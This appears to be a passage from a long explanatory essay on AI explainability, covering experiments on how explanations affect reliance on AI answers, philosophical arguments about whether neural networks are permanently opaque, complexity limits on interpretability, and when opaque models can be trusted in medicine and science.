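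Book reviews were an exception, because people who saw the explanation did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less by noticing them.

The researchers also tried showing people the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the AI's uncertain answers, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. They may have had good reason to doubt the AI without knowing the right answer themselves.

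### Clinicians and a biased diagnosis

Experts should have an advantage, because they know what a sensible reason looks like in their field. The US Food and Drug Administration has called for medical AI to be transparent enough for clinicians to review its reasoning. In a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such a review works, using 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

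The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. They then saw six cases with an AI's ratings, and about half of them also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the AI had relied on. The researchers had deliberately biased the AI in three of these cases. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

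The table gives the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points:

| AI model | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians had lost, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped a little. But they did not solve the problem, since clinicians who saw that the AI was unreliable could have ignored it and scored about 73%.

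Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the heatmaps obviously wrong and expected people to notice. She told her university that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. A highlighted collarbone, for example, doesn't show that the model is estimating the patient's age. DeGrave and colleagues, who studied the COVID-19 networks, also had to interpret puzzling highlights, but they could alter the X-rays and run the network again, while Jabbour's participants could only look at the picture. The participants also took an online survey and were younger than average, so clinicians on a ward might behave differently.

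Other medical studies have had mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviews 13 studies that compared performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In some studies, explanations of incorrect advice appropriately lowered clinicians' trust. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further increase with the map was not statistically significant.

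Averages across many fields are similar. Felix Haag's meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), covers 4,589 participants. People did better with an AI that gave explanations than with no AI, but little better than with the AI's answer alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites another meta-analysis that found no additional effect of explanations. However, explanations could still help in some tasks and do harm in others, even if their average effect is near zero.

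### Answers from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. These explanations mostly argue that the answer is right and may not describe how the model reached it. For Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, the question was how they affect people who can't easily tell whether the answer is right. The researchers gave 308 American adults difficult questions with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither:

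| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The overall accuracy is the average of people's accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong. It is low because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links alone raised agreement with right answers and cut agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of that cut.

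Links helped even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong and links were available, people who opened at least one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. Some of this difference may come from other differences between people who check sources and people who don't.

Explanations could also reveal a mistake. One response contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, though, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

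Later experiments have tested longer explanations, including chains of thought. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school and could follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each group:

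| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a chain of thought accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers whether or not they are right. That conclusion better fits the results for one-sided arguments. Showing people arguments both for and against an answer was the most promising approach, since they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation.

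Even this result is weak evidence, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The standard error of the difference between two such groups is about

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about that size and could easily be due to chance.

People's sense of having understood the model was misleading. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them see how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. But a different model wrote that argument after DeepSeek-R1 had answered.

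Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but the explanation still raised their confidence. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many participants were probably relying on it too little, and the explanations did not correct that.

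More persuasive explanations don't seem to help people catch wrong decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also saw a neutral explanation, but lower among those who saw one designed to persuade.

The newer experiments have not overturned the older finding that explanations often increase agreement with wrong answers. But they suggest that people do better when given something to check, such as a source or a counterargument, than when given another reason to agree.

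### When checking is easier than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether checking an answer is worth the effort. In a simplified version of their account, a person checks if

p × B > C

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, B is the benefit of catching the mistake and C is the cost of checking. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 50 cents, a check is worth 10 cents on average. If a right answer earns one cent, the check is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother. An explanation encourages checking only if it lowers C.

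The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path through the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could check the suggestion by following the path instead of solving the maze.

In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide and 50 high, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance and helped people choose the right exit more often. It did not reduce over-reliance in small and medium-sized mazes. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than the answer alone, because people had to trace every step themselves. Over-reliance also fell when the bonus for a right answer was 50 cents instead of one cent.

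In the most obvious version, the path changed colour where it went through a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people will reject an AI's answer if they can easily see the mistake.

This account helps explain many of the other results. Someone can check the claim about Brazil by comparing two numbers, which is much easier than researching the population of a continent. An X-ray heatmap doesn't make checking easier in this way, because a clinician still has to make the diagnosis to know whether the AI's answer is right. A list of SHAP scores has the same limitation.

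An explanation can help people catch mistakes even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe how the AI reached its decision. For example, a path through a maze proves that an exit is correct however the AI found it. A perfectly faithful description of a network's arithmetic might not help people at all.

But the maze experiments were unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible error. A language model can write a fluent argument for a false answer, and finding the flaw may take as much knowledge as answering the question. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* offers better evidence from a realistic task, in which people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. In some cases, participants who had first answered wrongly changed to the right answer after seeing the explanation for the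 AI's wrong answer.

The effort of checking can't fully explain why people accept wrong answers. If people simply skipped a difficult check and accepted the AI's answer, they should accept wrong answers equally often with or without an explanation. In the experiments by Bansal and Kim, they accepted more wrong answers when given explanations. Overload might account for some of this, but Kim and colleagues also point to misplaced trust. People may take fluent writing as a sign of expertise, or assume that an AI that gives reasons must have good ones. In their study, 28 people wrote that they had rejected answers because there was no explanation. The written maze directions did not make people accept wrong answers more often, perhaps because a list of turns sounds less like an argument.

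Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's reasons, for instance by imposing a short wait. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance, but people also accepted fewer right answers. People in that experiment performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports that marking uncertain words in a language model's answer, or withholding a direct answer, made people less likely to accept mistakes, but often took more of their time and did not reliably help them decide when to trust the model.

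## Are some networks beyond human understanding in principle?

Participants in experiments on explanations usually have a few minutes to judge each answer and cannot study the network that produced it. With more time, more training or a better explanation, they might catch more mistakes. Some philosophers argue that people could not understand certain computations even with unlimited help, because of the kind of beings they are. If so, part of the opacity of neural networks is permanent.

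### More steps than anyone could examine

Paul Humphreys, whose definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time, also describes a form that no amount of time could remove. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process essentially opaque to someone if it is impossible, given that person's nature, for them to know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning all the parts of it that matter for knowledge. He had computer simulations in mind, such as models of the climate. In outline, his argument is:

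1. A process is transparent to a person only if they can know all of its relevant elements.
2. A large computation has more relevant elements than any human being could examine.
3. Large computations are therefore essentially opaque to human beings.

The argument clearly covers large language models if every multiplication counts as a relevant element, since a person would need thousands of years to check a single token, but it is doubtful that every multiplication does count. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements are relevant. Humphreys needs important elements that are too numerous to examine. If a scientist divides a climate simulation into large elements, such as the calculation of the whole planet's state on a given date, there are few enough for the scientist to know what each one produced. If the elements are single additions,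 there are far too many to examine, but most of them hardly seem to matter.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a repair in 2018. On their definition, a process is opaque to people who cannot survey all the steps of its justification, which Beisbart takes to mean that they cannot check by hand whether it is correct. This makes the claim clear and almost certainly true of large networks, but it is now a claim about checking. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion takes a billion steps, and nobody could check them all by hand. Yet anyone who knows the formula

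1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

can see that the total must be 500,000,000,500,000,000, and can learn in a minute why the formula works.

Humphreys similarly concedes that if mathematicians found a direct solution to equations that scientists now have to simulate, the relation between the model and its application would no longer be opaque. People would have a better description, though human nature would be the same. Calling any particular network essentially opaque is therefore risky, because it amounts to predicting that nobody will ever find such a description of it.

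San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which also makes a sharp line between the knowable and the unknowable less plausible. Humphreys's definition of opacity also covers many things besides networks. A 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber points out that many processes in our own brains are inaccessible to us, even though we can track their inputs and outputs.

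### Concepts that people do not share

Humphreys later shifted his focus from the number of steps to what the steps represent. Ratti (2026) reports in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado asked in 2017 whether some of a network's representations are permanently unknowable because they correspond to no familiar concept in human language. If so, people might be unable to understand a network even if it were small enough to examine in full.

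Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, has developed this idea furthest. Fazi (2021), in *Beyond Human*, takes the example of a handwritten zero. A person might recognise it as an upright oval. A network that learns from thousands of scans finds patterns of lighter and darker pixels that no programmer would have thought to describe. Her argument can be summarised as follows:

1. Deep networks form their own abstractions, which people did not design and would not have formed.
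2. One party can convey an abstraction to another only if the two share some common ground of experience.
3. People and computers have no such common ground.
4. The abstractions of networks are therefore incommensurable with human ones, and anyone who tries to translate them may find that there is nothing to translate.

"Incommensurable" means lacking a common measure. Fazi takes the word from the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who used it in the 1960s for scientific theories whose terms do not match up. She presents her conclusion as a risk and leaves open what a successful explanation would look like.

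The weakest premise is that people must share an experience to share an abstraction. Mathematicians reason about spaces with 1,000 dimensions, though nobody has seen one. Zoologists can explain how a bat uses echoes to find a moth without knowing what that is like for the bat. They do it by describing what the bat responds to and how it uses the information, and researchers can measure both in a network.

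Fazi also reports Kuhn's distinction between translating and interpreting a term, which weakens her own conclusion. Translating a term requires an equivalent in the other language, but interpreting it only requires making it intelligible. No English word covers both the sound "iy" and the phrase "do it yourself", but one sentence can describe a neuron that responds to both. A network's concepts could therefore be untranslatable in Kuhn's sense and still be explainable.

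The premise that networks form abstractions unlike ours has better support, but the known cases do not suggest that people cannot understand unfamiliar abstractions. Few people would add 36 and 59 by the two parallel routes that Claude 3.5 Haiku used, but most can follow a description of them. Researchers can also now give ordinary names to many neurons in language models. These successes do not refute Fazi, because researchers report the parts they managed to interpret, and any concepts that nobody could grasp would be among the parts that remain unexplained. But a part may also remain unexplained because nobody has studied it for long enough.

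### What data might reveal one day

Vincent Müller, a philosopher of AI, calls opacity "deep" if no expert could remove it. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes this from two milder problems. Opacity is shallow if a bank could explain why its system refused a loan but chooses not to. In the standard black-box problem, the bank's own analysts do not know why the system refused the loan. Opacity is deep if the analysts cannot possibly know what the system might do.

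Müller's argument is about privacy, although the definition sounds as if it is about networks. Suppose a hospital wants to publish medical records without names and has to say whether anyone could identify the patients.

1. To answer, the hospital must know everything that anyone could ever derive from the records.
2. That depends on methods that nobody has invented yet, and on other data that someone might combine with the records.
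3. Nobody can know these in advance.
4. Even a perfect expert therefore cannot justify an answer.

Researchers have repeatedly identified people in data that seemed safe to publish, which is good evidence for the worry. The argument's weakest claim is that the hospital would have to foresee every future method. A guarantee can cover methods that nobody has foreseen, and Müller himself describes such a guarantee.

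Imagine a survey that asks whether people have ever taken an illegal drug. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If p is the true share of people who have taken a drug, the share who say "yes" is

y = p/2 + 1/4

Someone who has taken a drug says "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who has not says "yes" 25% of the time. If 35% of people say "yes", then 20% have taken the drug. The researchers learn this share, but they can't be sure about any individual. Even future methods can't extract more from a single answer than these probabilities allow. The protection comes from how the researchers collected the data, so they did not have to predict anything.

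Müller's argument works better for data already collected without such protection, but it still does not show that anyone is unable to understand a network. A team could know exactly how a network reaches its answers and not know what a future analyst might infer from its training data. Similarly, chemists understand water very well without knowing every reaction it could take part in.

### Explanations that are hard to find

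Mathematical results might seem to be firmer evidence of a limit than philosophical arguments. Several concern sufficient reasons, which are sets of input features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. If a network approves loans for anyone with a high income or a guarantor, a high income alone is a sufficient reason for approving an applicant who has both. For a network that computes the XOR of two inputs, neither input alone is a sufficient reason, because changing the other always flips the output.

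The shortest sufficient reason is an attractive explanation because it leaves out everything that was not needed. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard it is to find, along with the answers to some related questions. They considered models with on/off inputs and a yes-or-no output:

| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Network without hidden layers | Network with hidden layers |
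|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would flip it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Does this set of features guarantee it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |

"Easy" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no known method achieves this in every case, and that none exists if a standard assumption of computer science is correct. The obvious method is to try every combination, but 100 on/off features have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer testing a billion a second would need around 40 trillion years.

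This problem doesn't arise in a network without hidden layers, because each feature adds a fixed amount to the total. A program can rank the features by how much they support the decision and take them from the top until the decision is certain. Hidden layers allow the effect of one feature to depend on the others, so this ranking no longer works. Under further assumptions, Barceló and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest change to an input that alters the decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

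These results fit the common view that deep networks are harder to interpret than simple models, but the case of decision trees shows why the results are a poor measure of human understanding. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a tree, yet trees are the standard example of a model that people can read. To learn why a tree rejected a loan application, a person can follow the branches from top to bottom and get a correct explanation, though it may be longer than necessary.

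The results apply to computers as much as to people. Humphreys's essential opacity depends on the nature of the agent, whereas an intractable search would be infeasible for any agent, human or not. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the worst case and that most definitions of interpretability involve human judgement, which their mathematics leaves out.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, found similar obstacles inside networks. They asked how hard it is to find a small circuit that can reproduce a network's output by itself. Finding one is hard even for a single input, and harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Making the network shallower doesn't remove the difficulty. A program also can't reliably find a circuit close to the smallest.

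They then showed that it is easy to find a circuit that gives the right output for a particular input, along with one neuron that the circuit can't do without, if the circuit doesn't have to be the smallest. One way is to list the neurons in any order and remove more and more of them. If the full network gives the right output and an empty one does not, then at some point removing a single neuron must turn a right output into a wrong one. A program can find such a point by testing the middle of the list and then repeatedly halving the part that contains the change. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests.

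For example, suppose that only x₁ is on in the XOR network that counts its inputs. Removing h₂ leaves the output at 1, and removing h₁ as well changes it to 0. The circuit is therefore h₁ alone, which is also the neuron it can't do without. In a large network, a circuit found this way may contain thousands of unnecessary neurons, and it may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think that some existing methods solve this easier problem, which would explain why the circuits they find are sometimes useful but often larger than necessary or wrong on new inputs.

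Training could give networks a structure that makes small circuits easier to find than in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say the evidence so far is against it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites one piece of such evidence, an experiment in which a method for finding circuits gave markedly different results when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. This shows that present methods are unstable, but a stable description may still be possible. OpenAI's experiments with sparse networks suggest that developers can make circuits smaller by changing how they train a model.

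### Why a much shorter explanation must sometimes be wrong

Another kind of result concerns the length of an explanation, however long it takes to find. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that imitates the network f, and proves that

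if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

where c is a constant that does not depend on the network. The proof is short. If g agreed with f on every input, the program for g would also compute f. The shortest program for f would then be no longer than the program for g, which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

A counting argument shows that most functions have no short description. With five on/off inputs there are 32 possible cases, so a table of a function's outputs takes 32 bits. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, such functions, but fewer than 2²³, or about 8.4 million, programs of 22 bits or less. At most one function in 512 can therefore have a program at least ten bits shorter than its table.

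Trained networks are not typical functions, however. A network that performs well on new inputs must have found some pattern in its training data, and a randomly chosen table has none. Researchers can't prove this for a given network by calculating its Kolmogorov complexity, because no general method for doing so exists. A short description may exist even if researchers fail to find it.

The length of the shortest program that produces something is also a poor guide to how well people can understand it. A telephone directory has no short description, since people's names don't predict their numbers, but it is easy to understand. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, has a short description but is hard to understand. If its random choices come from a fixed starting number, then the rules of chess, the training code and that number are enough to recreate the network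 exactly. This description is far shorter than a list of the network's millions of weights, but reading it would not tell a chess player why AlphaZero sacrificed a bishop.

Rao's theorem also establishes only that a simple explanation is wrong at least once, not how often it is wrong. People are used to explanations with some errors. Newton's theory of gravity gets the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit wrong by about a hundredth of a degree per century, but it still explains nearly all planetary motion. Explanations of single decisions are even easier to get right, because they only need to be accurate for similar inputs. If moving an input by up to a distance r changes the output only slightly, then "the output stays about the same" accurately describes what happens within that distance, though it isn't very informative.

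Errors in an explanation matter most when people don't know where the explanation fails. "The network steers by the edges of the road" would have described Pomerleau's driving network well on ordinary highway, but not when the vehicle reached a bridge. Pomerleau could not have predicted that failure from the explanation's length or its average accuracy.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

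None of these arguments identifies a trained network that people could never understand. A more direct approach is to try to teach people something that a network has learned and they haven't.

Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) did this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. AlphaZero plays better than any human and learned without studying human games, so it might have concepts that chess players lack. The researchers recorded its activations as it evaluated different continuations from the same position. They looked for a direction in those activations that involved as few units as possible and separated the continuations AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept.

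They filtered out candidate concepts that were not teachable or not new. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checking whether this version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. To test whether the concept was new, they compared it with patterns in the network's activations for human games and for AlphaZero's own games.

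Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. They first tried a set of puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or definitions for the concepts. All four scored higher on the final puzzles than on the first, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

This is encouraging evidence against the idea that people cannot understand machine concepts. The grandmasters shared no experience with AlphaZero in Fazi's sense, but they seem to have learned something from examples alone. However, the study was small. Each grandmaster solved only a dozen or so puzzles in each stage, so the smallest gain amounts to about one puzzle. If the grandmasters had learned nothing, and each had an even chance of doing better or worse, all four would still have improved one time in 16. The study also had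 no control group that solved the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so practice might explain some of the improvement.

The filtering is a more serious problem for the question of limits in principle. Before the grandmasters saw any concepts, the researchers had thrown out those that another network could not learn from examples. These might well have included a concept that no human could grasp. The experiment can therefore show that some of AlphaZero's unusual knowledge is within human reach, but not that all of it is.

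The grandmasters also learned to find moves, which is different from being able to explain them. A player may sense that a quiet queen move is right without being able to say why. Chess players value this intuition, but it would not help an outsider who wanted to know the reason for a move.

### Solutions that work and proofs that nobody has read

Physicists may soon face the same problem, with more at stake than in chess. Mario Krenn, who uses AI to design physics experiments, worries that machines will find solutions that work but that physicists cannot understand. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), he and his colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment in particle physics. It would be enormously useful, but they think scientists would still want to know how it made its predictions. They suggest that one sign of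 a machine's real understanding would be that it could pass that understanding on to a human expert, which is much the same test that the grandmasters took.

Krenn later worked with Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, on AI-designed detectors for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes. Some of the designs at first seemed incomprehensible to the physicists. One included an extra three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before reaching the sensor. Adhikari's team later realised that the ring probably reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian theorists had described decades earlier. The design had seemed strange because physicists had neglected this principle, and once they remembered it they could follow the design. Krenn worries about designs that no earlier idea would explain.

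Mathematics now has a more extreme example. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct.

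One person reading 40 hours a week, at ten seconds a line, would need more than 20 years to read all 17 million lines of the proof. To know that the hypothesis is true without reading them, people only had to check that the statement at the top of the proof was the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program was sound.

Philosophers had debated a smaller case decades earlier. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any flat map. They needed a computer to check more than 1,000 arrangements. Thomas Tymoczko complained in 1979 that the proof was not surveyable, since mathematicians could not check it by hand. As Beisbart notes, Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken had surveyed the arrangements, with the help of a computer. Lean makes Teller's reply more convincing with respect to checking. But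 Beisbart argues that opacity involves more than checking, and that a method is opaque to the degree that people have difficulty knowing and understanding why its results arise. By that standard, the first version of the Riemann proof was highly opaque even though it had been checked almost perfectly.

That version was also much longer than a proof had to be. By 25 November there was a version of only 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he confirmed it with his own computer checks. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in about five weeks. Reading a line is not the same as understanding it, and a shorter proof can be harder to follow if it leaves out helpful steps. But the proof's length on 20 November did not show that it would always be too long to read.

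Two months before the proof appeared, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They said companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

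Ratti describes how a tool can change a field's goals. In cancer research, he argues, biologists cannot turn a large machine learning model into an account of which parts of a cell cause a tumour and how they interact. They can use the same model to sort tumours into types and compare the results with laboratory and clinical measurements. The model's opacity does little harm when it is used for sorting. But if the model sorts well, researchers may begin to favour sorting over the explanations they originally wanted. This can happen without any limit on human understanding, because researchers can choose to put less effort into understanding.

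Mathematicians can still study the 76,000-line argument for the Riemann hypothesis, look for its main ideas and rewrite them in a form that others can learn. If they succeed, they will understand why the hypothesis is true, even if nobody ever works out how the network inside Claude came up with the argument.

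## Is understanding needed before a decision can be trusted or justified?

People can trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how Claude found it, because a computer has checked every line. Few decisions can be checked that way. No program can certify that a network is right to recommend sending a patient home or refusing someone a loan. Some philosophers think a good record of accuracy is enough. Some computer scientists want a model people can read, at least when mistakes would be serious. A third view is that institutions owe reasons to the people they judge, however accurate the model is. A case from an American hospital is a good test of all three views.

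### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes how a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat low-risk patients at home and keep its beds for the others. The team tried several methods, including neural networks and software that produced readable rules, and the networks were right most often. But when the researchers and doctors read the rules, they found one that would send home pneumonia patients who also had asthma, even though doctors know that these patients are especially vulnerable.

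The pattern in the records was real. The hospital's policy was to put pneumonia patients with asthma in intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they almost never developed severe complications. Their risk looked low because of the treatment that the rule would have taken away. Rich Caruana and his colleagues, who recounted the case in 2015, reasoned that the networks must have learned the same pattern, but nobody could have found it by reading their weights.

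Some invented numbers show why testing didn't reveal the danger. Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma develop complications in intensive care, and that 25% would develop them at home. The records contain only the first figure, so the model learns

P(complications | asthma, intensive care) = 0.05

but a doctor who is thinking of sending the patient home needs to know

P(complications | asthma, sent home) = 0.25

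Researchers usually test a model on records that they kept back from training. Those records come from the same hospital with the same policy, so 5% is the right answer there too. One common measure of error is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a complication and 0 otherwise. For the patients with asthma, the results are:

- Predicting 5%: 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475
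- Predicting 25%: 0.05 × 0.75² + 0.95 × 0.25² = 0.0875

The dangerous prediction gets the better score. Collecting more records from the same hospital would only make the model more certain of the 5%.

### Trusting a good record

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often does without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribed lithium for mood disorders without knowing how it worked. They relied on evidence that the drugs were effective. Theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong, and London thinks patients may suffer if hospitals choose a less accurate model because it is easier to explain.

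In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) offer a general theory of this kind, which they call computational reliabilism. They wrote it for computer simulations but expect much of it to apply to other uses of computers. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next one will be good, while a lucky one from an unreliable machine does not. Similarly, researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results without following its steps if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

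They still need grounds for thinking that it does. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such grounds, the first of which has two parts, verification and validation. The pneumonia model would have done well on most of them:

| Source | What it involves | Would it have exposed the asthma problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking that the program carries out the intended mathematics | No, because it did |
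| Validation | Comparing the results with observations | Not if the observations were the hospital's own records |
| Robustness analysis | Seeing whether very different models agree | No, because the rules and the networks had probably learned the same pattern |
| History of use | Looking at past successes and failures | Only after the model had harmed patients |
| Expert knowledge | Asking people who know the field | Yes, once the doctors could read the rule |

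Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own, because it can be idiosyncratic. In Pittsburgh, however, expert knowledge was the source that worked, because one of the models was readable.

A reliabilist can reply that the model never had a good record for the job it was meant to do. Durán and Formanek adopt an account of validation that includes extending the comparison to the conditions in which people will use the model. The team had evidence about patients who received the usual treatment, but not about patients sent home on the model's advice. A randomised trial, the normal way to test a drug, would have supplied that evidence by comparing the two groups.

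This reply successfully defends reliabilism, since a model that passed such a trial would deserve trust whether or not anyone understood it. But the trial would have revealed the problem by harming patients with asthma, while reading the rule revealed it without harming anyone. For a reliabilist, a post-hoc explanation is optional, but it can be a low-risk way to find out where a model's good record stops applying.

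### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Doboszewski and Elder apply the reliabilist approach to astronomy. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world to photograph black holes. Its data are sparse and noisy, so algorithms have to fill in the gaps, and the analysis takes years. The famous picture released in 2019 used observations from 2017, and one released in 2025 used observations from 2021. Machine learning could speed this up, and Doboszewski and Elder think that astronomers can trust even a completely opaque method if they take certain precautions:

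- They train it on data that cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- They keep track of biases that their own choices may have introduced.
- They first test it on objects that they have already studied by other means.
- If they use it on something new, they check that its results agree with those of independent methods.

A model's accuracy can depend on its training data. In cosmology, a model trained on galaxies from one simulation program estimated the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy. It failed on galaxies from a different program, and because the model was opaque, the researchers could not easily tell what it had learned from the first program.

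The word "independent" matters in the last precaution. At Pittsburgh, the rules and the networks were derived from the same records, so their agreement was no evidence that asthma protects anyone. Doctors' existing knowledge of asthma was independent of those records.

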